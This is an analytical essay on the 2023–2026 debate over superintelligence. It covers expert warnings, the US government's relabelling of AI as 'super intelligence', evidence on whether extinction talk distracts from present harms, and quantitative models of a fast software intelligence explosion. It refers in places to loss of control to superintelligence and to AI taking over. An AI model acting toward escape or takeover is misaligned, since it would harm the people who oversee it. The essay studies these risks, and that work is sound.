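Journalists need an event to report, so an expert who has worried about AI for ten years becomes news by signing a letter. A letter's influence shows most clearly when others repeat its wording. Bareis and colleagues found that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" when addressing the European Parliament in September 2023, repeating the Center for AI Safety's statement of that May.

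A resignation can shift the emphasis of debate even faster, without any change in the technology. Nine days after Coxon's posts, the website of a television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), which reported that people in the AI industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

Publicity also fades, as it did after the Bletchley summit, even when experts' beliefs stay the same. Hinton and Bengio kept giving warnings through 2024, while governments turned to products and competition.

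However, a letter alone is not enough to shift the debate. More than 100,000 people signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, yet that winter prominent developers told people to expect a longer wait. Letters and resignations also respond to earlier developments. The 2023 pause letter centred on GPT-4, and Coxon resigned over what he had seen companies doing. Such events can explain why the debate moved in a particular week, but a fuller explanation has to include what prompted them.

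### How "AGI" and "superintelligence" changed meaning

Experts can also seem to change the subject when they have only changed their vocabulary. "AGI" was once a rallying term for a few researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines during the slump of the 1990s. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that people considered anyone who talked that way "a nutcase". He and his colleagues expected AGI to come first and superintelligence later.

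Then business leaders adopted the term, and people came to use it for both existing models and superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. As some people began to say that AGI already existed, those who wanted to describe something more advanced probably needed another word.

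Companies have contributed to the change in emphasis. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) traces Meta's use of "personal superintelligence" to July 2025. At that time, "superintelligence" still referred to future systems, at least in principle. The day after Trump's United Nations speech, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already meant hypothetical machines with abilities beyond people's.

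On 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That legal definition covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Six days earlier, Sanders and Casar had proposed banning superintelligence, by which they meant machines that exceed human cognition. The same term now described both the machines they wanted to ban and programs already running on government computers.

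On 8 October, Trump wrote that the White House would regard anyone who kept using the old term as an enemy, according to Moon (2026), in the Korean article *'SI' Instead of 'AI'*. SpaceX switched to "SI" in its quarterly report. Microsoft kept "AI" in its results but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders, while Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI". Musk said his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Huang began calling data centres "superintelligence factories".

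Some company representatives told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" to the president and federal officials, and others doubted that the term would catch on anywhere else. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of Americans preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". A speaker's choice of term that autumn therefore reflected the audience much more than when the speaker expected machines to surpass people.

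A keyword count can mislead if a new official name for ordinary AI includes the word "superintelligence". Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements about AI concern machines beyond human ability, and all 50 use that word. The next month, the subjects are identical, but 100 of the other 950 statements use the new name. A search for "superintelligence" now finds 150 statements, so the topic's apparent share of attention triples from 5% to 15%.

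Some of the hits will be false. On 13 November, with flights grounded across the United States, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, as quoted in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). A program searching for a senior official linking superintelligence to a national emergency would have counted this reply, although Mullin was using the administration's new name for AI.

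The relabelling also extends to an earlier programme. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the original order for a government science programme, uses the term "artificial intelligence (AI)". The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now lists the same programme, under its 2025 date, as an "SI-for-Science initiative". A researcher using the current site could wrongly conclude that the government was promoting superintelligence ten months before it adopted the word. Using archived copies avoids that mistake. Spelling helps a little to distinguish the government's term from the hypothetical machine, since the government writes "super intelligence" as two words and most writers on the machine use one, but reporters transcribing a speech can choose either. The only dependable method is to judge what each passage describes.

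### Testing the explanations on 2023 and autumn 2026

A change in terminology is very unlikely to have caused the 2023 shift in emphasis. The extinction statement did not contain the word "superintelligence", and the pause letter referred to "nonhuman minds", so a keyword search would have missed much of the alarm expressed that year.

New results changed some minds in 2023. Hinton and Bengio both pointed to what language models could do, and neither said a letter had persuaded him. Answers to the AI Impacts surveys shifted in the same direction between 2022 and 2023, although the respondents were different. The letters then brought private worry into the news. Nobody can say how much of the coverage was due to the models and how much to the letters, because GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared within about a week of each other.

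Commercial interest explains the later part of that year better than the beginning, because academics and campaigners had raised the alarm by March, and the main benefits to companies came in the summer. The arrival of new participants doesn't explain why the debate shifted toward superintelligence, since ChatGPT also gave critics of present harms a larger audience. Safety groups had wealthy donors and organisations ready to gather signatures, which probably helped their subject prevail.

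METR's report cannot have started the alarm in autumn 2026, because it came out on 5 November, after Coxon resigned on 8 September and Amodei published his essay four days later. In August, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project had moved their dates only slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The public debate turned to superintelligence about two months before these forecasters made their large revision.

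New results could still be the underlying cause if insiders saw them first. Amodei said in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, and METR later found an acceleration in Anthropic's own data. This evidence makes it less likely that the September warnings were invented, but it doesn't explain why people spoke in September rather than June. Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident explain that timing better. Not everyone who followed the argument was persuaded. On 27 September the writer Ramez Naam published a skeptic's case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), on a blog whose owner he had long debated in private about self-improving AI.

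Relabelling distorted the record in autumn 2026, but only from 22 September, when Trump proposed the new name at the United Nations. The two weeks from 8 to 21 September are therefore largely unaffected. If superintelligence took a much larger share of expert statements in those weeks than a year earlier, Trump's campaign could not be the reason. From 22 September, counts based on the word alone are nearly useless for statements by American officials and some executives.

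Belief and self-interest are the hardest to separate, because the people with the earliest evidence of faster progress also own shares in the companies producing it. An executive who sincerely expects superintelligence and one who only wants investors to expect it would give much the same speech. Coxon's lost shares and the AI Futures Project's willingness to postpone its dates are good evidence that they are sincere, but we can infer little from this about Altman or Amodei, who have not had to choose between their warnings and their companies.

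## Does talk of superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Critics of superintelligence talk dispute its predictions, and they also object that it diverts attention from people whom AI is harming now. Legislatures have limited sitting days and foundations have limited budgets, so time or money spent on a speculative danger can't also be spent on present harms. This *distraction argument* doesn't depend on anybody's motives, because even a sincere warning takes up time that could have gone to something else.

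Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded in Undark in 2023 to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. He thought most of the signatories he knew were sincere, and he accepted that people could in theory address both present harms and extinction risk. But "in practice, money and attention are finite", he wrote, and he thought the signatories had partly acknowledged this by asking for extinction risk to be made a "priority".

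The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described how social problems compete for public attention in the American Journal of Sociology in 1988. Newspapers and other public arenas have a limited "carrying capacity", and a problem needs continual drama to keep its place in them. On this account, the prospect of human extinction has an advantage over a harm such as a faulty credit score because it is more dramatic.

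*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) traces the complaint to at least 2016, when the researcher Kate Crawford called fears of existential risk a distraction from AI's real problems. Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have since made the argument, as have Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, the editors of Nature, and Nick Clegg when he was a senior executive at Meta, a company with its own reasons to want regulators to look elsewhere. The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument. Ball (2026) made it in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) followed ten days later.

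These critics are making up to three different claims:

- *Public concern:* people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs.
- *Money:* funders pay for research on future systems that would otherwise have gone to research on present harms.
- *Law:* officials spend hearings, summits and bills on future models and neglect the ones in use.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about their jobs while a committee spends its whole session on superintelligence.

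### What headlines do to readers' worries

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested it with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

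Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how lurid they were.

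Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. If those headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative.

| What participants rated | First result | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
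| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck, so they adjusted for the number. After the adjustment, only the two figures in the table's top row and the +0.18 below them are clearly different from zero. The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in one study more worried about immediate harm too.

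The −0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and it did not recur. The margin of error around the +0.11 in Study 3, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had no British participants, so a real effect in Britain remains possible.

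Participants in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, these ratings mean that human extinction would be about as bad as biased software, so many participants probably interpreted the question more loosely than it was written.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. This is more careful than the paper's title and fits the evidence better. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, is less careful and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

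Survey ratings of concern cannot prove that talk of superintelligence leaves attention to present harms intact, because a respondent can rate both bias and extinction an 8. An official drawing up an agenda has limited time. In the few working days the House of Representatives had left before its election break in September 2026, any hearing on superintelligence would have displaced a hearing on something else.

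Research on other threats suggests that the difference between worry and attention matters. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked people's worries, their attention and news coverage in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, likewise found little decline in climate concern among 1,858 British residents surveyed before and during the pandemic. Hoes and Gilardi measured something much closer to worry than to attention. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open whether funding and regulation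 are affected.

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on officials. Researchers could brief some legislative staff on superintelligence and others on present harms, then ask both groups to fill a fixed number of hearing slots.

### Laws, searches and grants

Without such an experiment, researchers can look for signs that talk of extinction displaced attention to present harms after it became news in the spring of 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on an analysis from the end of that year that did this and found little displacement.

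President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and was the best evidence in policy that talk of superintelligence had not drawn attention from present harms. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit seemed to give present harms less attention, since three of its four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Its organisers replied that other international bodies and national laws were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

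A list of subjects in an executive order doesn't show how much effort went into each, or what the order would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction. O'Shaughnessy saw attention shift away from present harms in the same months, in voluntary commitments that did not cover products already on sale. He also worried that treating superintelligence as a matter of national security would move the discussion to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have little access. Present harms could then stay on the agenda but have fewer people arguing for action on them.

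The evidence from Google searches is weaker. The analysis estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for fourteen topics, people and organisations connected with present harms or military AI. It found no clear effect for ten of them. Interest in Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased systems, appeared to rise. Interest in copyright appeared to fall by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1, which is some evidence against the conclusion that present harms lost little attention.

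These estimates all deserve little weight because they assume that no outside event affected two kinds of search at once, which a new lawsuit or chatbot could easily do. Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before, but journalists were quoting them as opponents of the extinction warnings. A reader who discovered Bender through that coverage may not have learned anything about biased software.

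Grants provide more concrete evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, following an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

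So these groups were not running out of money, though two funders are a small sample and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. The totals also don't show what share of all AI funding went to work on present harms, and that share may have fallen even as the grants grew. But most philanthropic money for safety came from effective altruists, who would probably not have given it to the Algorithmic Justice League even if they had never heard of superintelligence. If talk of superintelligence did displace funding for present harms, it more likely did so in government and company budgets, which the analysis did not examine.

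### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, restated the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public attention towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

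For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually downplayed risks. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake, as when Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk.

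They found the argument "largely unsupported" but conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, a company worried about bias might spend money on removing prejudice from its training data, and someone worried about loss of control might think that money wasted.

A defender of the argument has good replies to this. Calo's version requires only that resources are limited and that talk of extinction uses some of them. It doesn't depend on any of the four effects, so refuting the claims about hype and executives doesn't refute it. The California example can also support the argument. Legislators, lobbyists and some of the best-known researchers in the field spent months fighting over SB 1047, which never became law, and they could have spent those months on hiring software. Much of the evidence also comes from 2023 and 2024, and it relies on Biden's order, which lasted only until January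 2025.

Swoboda and colleagues can answer that attention to AI is not a fixed quantity. Alarm about extinction may bring in politicians who would otherwise have spent the week on farm subsidies, and some of them will then take up deepfakes as well. That is plausible, and Hoes and Gilardi's +0.18 hints at something similar in readers. Still, it is as much an empirical claim as the one it answers, and nobody has measured it in a legislature. (One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not entirely a view from outside.)

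Much of the disagreement is about how great the danger is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, a hearing about it is no distraction, but if the chance is one in a billion, almost any hearing is a waste. Calling the subject a distraction assumes something close to the lower figure. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which criticises the Nature editorial, takes its title from the opposing principle that even a small probability deserves serious attention when the possible damage is enormous. A critic can accept that principle and still reply, as Andrew Ng did with his remark about Mars, that attention is useful only if people can do something productive with it.

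### Dropping "near-term" and "long-term"

Several researchers had tried to reconcile the two sides before ChatGPT made their dispute famous. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they could unite around a shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations that begin with privacy or bias may still be shaping AI when it is far more capable, so people worried about the distant future should care how those turn out. They also argued that people working on present harms could use the other side's forecasts.

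Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and questioned the words themselves. They found writers using "near-term" for problems that exist *today* and "long-term" for problems that need *more advanced AI*, which are not opposites. They proposed four separate scales:

- *Capabilities:* how advanced the AI has to be.
- *Impacts:* how soon the effects on society come, and how far into the future they reach.
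- *Certainty:* how well people understand the problem.
- *Extremity:* how large the harm is.

Suppose a program that screens job applicants passes 20% of qualified men but only 15% of equally qualified women. If ten employers use ten unrelated programs with this fault, a qualified woman who applies to all of them has about a 20% chance of being rejected by every one, and a qualified man about 11%. If all ten use the same program and it always gives the same applicant the same result, her chance rises to 85% and his to 80%. The AI is no more capable, but the harm to both is far greater and harder to escape by applying elsewhere.

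Now suppose employers train the next program on the people they hired with this one. The exclusion could last for decades. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes a danger of this kind, in which biased systems, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies together lock in extreme inequality. Here is how the cases compare with a loss of control over superintelligence:

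| | Women rejected this year | Women excluded for a generation | Loss of control to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Exist now | Exist now | Far beyond present systems |
| Impacts | Immediate | Build up over decades | Permanent; forecasts of the start range from a few years to never |
| Certainty | High, since auditors can count rejections | Low, since it depends on what employers and courts do | Low, with experts far apart |
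| Extremity | Serious for those affected | Very large | Possibly everyone |

The problem in the middle column involves only existing AI, but it is speculative and its effects are long-lasting, so it fits neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such problems because of the two labels, and they placed their own work in this middle category.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage existing AI does to society could make other existential risks worse. A country with broken politics would plausibly handle a pandemic or a dangerous AI system badly. But the paper doesn't estimate how likely its mechanisms are, so a funder can't use it to estimate how much fixing a present harm, such as a flawed hiring program, would reduce existential risk.

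Better vocabulary doesn't create time for more hearings either. *Bridging the gap* makes a more practical suggestion, which is to seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from law for people supporting the same policy for different reasons. Someone worried about bias and someone worried about AI takeover could both vote to let independent auditors inspect AI models without agreeing about superintelligence.

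### Have the two communities drawn closer?

Co-authorship patterns show little sign that talk of superintelligence draws attention from present harms. Of the 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that Roytburg and Miller studied, only 609, or 9.5%, used keywords from both safety and ethics. Starting from a safety researcher, one can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-authorship links, a real but modest drop from the 21.5% one could reach if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

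Roytburg and Miller's most alarming finding is less well supported. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities, which they interpret as a dangerous dependence on a few people. But the figure is still 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific people write with many others. The study also pools six years of data to measure these connections, so it cannot show whether the communities were converging.

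Experts may be less divided in their concerns than in their choice of co-authors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 AI risks, the three that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by centralised power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities, a typical safety concern, tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so no subject dominated. But the totals don't show whether the same people chose risks from both traditions, and a five-year horizon leaves out some of what safety researchers fear.

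Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two groups work together on projects such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats different groups of people fairly. They praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for explicitly combining safety and ethics in its mission, but point out that its call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

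## What is the case for a fast takeoff?

If takeoff lasted only six months, people would have to do nearly all their preparation for superintelligence before human-level AI arrived. People have argued since the 1960s that takeoff could be that short, but they have only recently quantified the argument.

### Good's inference

Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

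If such a machine exists, it can design machines better than people can, more or less by definition. That does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, which designs one 25% more capable, then 12.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none reaches two and a half times the ability of the first.

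Good's inference also leaves out how long each improvement would take. If each new machine takes ten years to build and test, progress will be slow however clever the designs are. And he compared the machine with "any man however clever", whereas thousands of people work on AI. A machine that beats the best single researcher could still make slower progress than the whole field, unless there were many copies of it.

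### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom tried to describe the speed of improvement in *Superintelligence*. His equation, as *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives it, is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. Most people in the current debate would call a six-month takeoff fast, but it is moderate on his scale.

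The important moment comes when the system does most of the work of improving itself. Optimisation power then grows along with intelligence, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1 and time runs in years, the equation gives these results:

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Time for the first three doublings of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years |
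| Stays the same | About 8 months each |
| Falls in proportion | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks |

In the last row, intelligence becomes infinite after exactly one year. No physical system can do that, so at some point recalcitrance would have to rise again.

The equation can't be used to work out which row describes the real world. It is closer to a definition of recalcitrance than a law of nature, since any history of progress would fit it after the fact. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence, so nobody can say when a system has become twice as intelligent.

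Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. When the right program appears, there may already be an *overhang*, a stock of powerful computers or written knowledge that it can use immediately. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion replied that each overhang could help only once and that both had probably been used up already. The argument would then have to depend on a huge increase in optimisation power. The objection has held up well for written knowledge, since language models have now been trained on a large part of it. Later versions of the argument mostly rely on an increase in optimisation power supplied by AI.

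In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains by using its thinking to become better at thinking. He looked for evidence in chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. He expected an intelligence explosion that might last anywhere from seconds to years. None of his analogies came from a field in which AI was improving AI, which helps explain why they left such a wide range.

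### Holding the chips fixed

Newer work uses quantities that researchers can at least estimate, rather than intelligence itself. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds modelled AI progress as the product of better software, better chips and more spending, with AI gradually taking over the research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or increases chip production. The software loop offers the most direct path to a fast takeoff because better software can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready, while the two chip loops depend on factories and machinery.

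Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, isolate the software loop by assuming that the supply of chips stops growing on the day AI can do all AI research. "Software" means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Chip supply would probably keep growing, so the assumption makes an explosion harder to achieve.

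They illustrate the loop with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run one researcher. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the work triples with each doubling of the workforce.

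If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, two researchers write the next three papers in six weeks, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. However many doublings there are, they all fit into eight months. So progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

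### How r determines the pace

Eth and Davidson express this condition as a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever done on it, doubles once. With an *r* of 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good. The time each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. Software doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative effort, so one doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of effort. Total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
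2. The total grows by the same factor every time, so the new work grows by that factor too. If *r* is 0.5, for example, the factor is 4. The total goes from 1 to 4 to 16, and the new work from 3 to 12.
3. AI is doing the research, and each doubling of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
4. The next doubling therefore has 2^(1/*r*) times as much work and twice as many workers. It takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

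Suppose the first doubling takes six months, which is about how long Eth and Davidson think a doubling of software efficiency has been taking with human researchers. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
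| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years | 512 years |

Small differences in *r* have a large effect. The thousandfold gain takes about three years if *r* is 1.2 and twelve years if it is 0.8. If *r* is 2, all the doublings after the tenth would together take less than three weeks, so again something outside the formula would have to stop the doublings.

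Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to share chips for experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore multiply the exponent by another number, *p*, which they estimate at 0.3. Ten doublings then take 39 months instead of 20 if *r* is 2, and 15 years instead of 512 if *r* is 0.5. Progress still speeds up only if *r* is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down much more gently than in the table.

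Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, but software still becomes about thirty times better in the first year. They roughly estimate that this is comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and chips combined, and it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

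### What is r?

Nobody can yet measure *r* for research done entirely by AI, so researchers estimate it from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That makes *r* about 4, though they warn that this estimate rests on questionable assumptions.

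The research group Epoch AI has done this more carefully for several fields. Eth and Davidson report its central estimates:

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

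Of these, image recognition most resembles how companies build language models, and its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. So even the most relevant data can't rule out a fizzle. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, because the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew. Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They raised the measured values because those leave out some improvements, such as abilities added after a model's main training.

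Five months later, Davidson and Houlden started from the same 1.4 and made five adjustments:

| Consideration | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, as measured | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after their main training | 4 |
| The chips available for experiments stop increasing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from working at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
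| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range for the final estimate is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance, slightly better than even, that progress would speed up at first. The adjustments affect the final estimate more than the original measurement does, and most of them are educated guesses. For example, they doubled *r* for greater capability after weighing experiments on small models, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, against studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1.

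Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because no program can do a top scientist's work on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by between six and sixteen factors of ten before reaching its limits. They base part of this range on the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^24 operations by the age of thirty. They assume that the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28 operations to train, so the brain would be ten thousand times more efficient at learning, which shows that such efficiency is physically possible. The rest of the range comes from possible improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material, and they admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

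### Copies, speed and existing chips

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. The size of the initial jump depends on how much research AI can do on the chips companies already own.

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Suppose some chips train a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days, and processing a word in training takes three times as much computing as writing one afterwards. In the next 100 days, the model could write 45 trillion words on the same chips, or about five million a second. If each copy writes ten words a second, the chips could run roughly 520,000 copies. Eth and Davidson likewise estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model in early 2025, and expect many millions within a few years.

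The number of copies that the training chips can run rises because companies usually use extra computing partly for a larger model and partly for more training data. If they use a hundred times as much computing for training, the best model is only about ten times larger and takes about ten times as much computing to run. The chips can then run about ten times as many copies as before.

A company can copy an AI in moments, whereas to get another human expert it has to find one or wait years while someone learns the subject. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy can include the original's memory as well as its program, so a thousand copies could start with everything the first one had learned about a project. They could then share what each discovered. Some could also think much faster than people, because a company can run each one on more chips.

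This resembles Bostrom's hardware overhang, except that the chips may already be in use. A company can move them from training models or serving customers to running AI researchers once that becomes the more valuable use.

The number of AI copies can exaggerate how much work they would do. The first AI to match human experts may need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this handicap to shrink quickly as software becomes more efficient, but the handicap could make a sudden increase more gradual.

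Davidson and Houlden define their starting point as the moment when AI can replace every human researcher with thirty equally good ones, each thinking thirty times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They estimate that software would improve only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Part of the evidence is a survey that asked AI researchers how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole. Only five people answered, and their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times.

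### How fast would it be overall?

Davidson and Houlden simulated thousands of futures using their ranges for the initial jump, *r*, *p* and the limits of software. They found about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. These years of progress are measured at the recent pace from software and chips combined. They think thirty years' progress in one year would take a radically new approach to building AI.

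Three years of progress separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay coherent, from ChatGPT. A leap of that size from AI as good as human researchers would plausibly produce something well beyond any person in many fields, though perhaps not full superintelligence. The same authors estimate that it would take roughly six years of progress from their starting point to reach AI vastly better than people at AI research, and roughly ten to reach AI vastly better than people at everything. Their model therefore makes a very rapid advance likely, but gives full superintelligence within a year only about a one-in-five chance.

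### The stages of "AI 2027"

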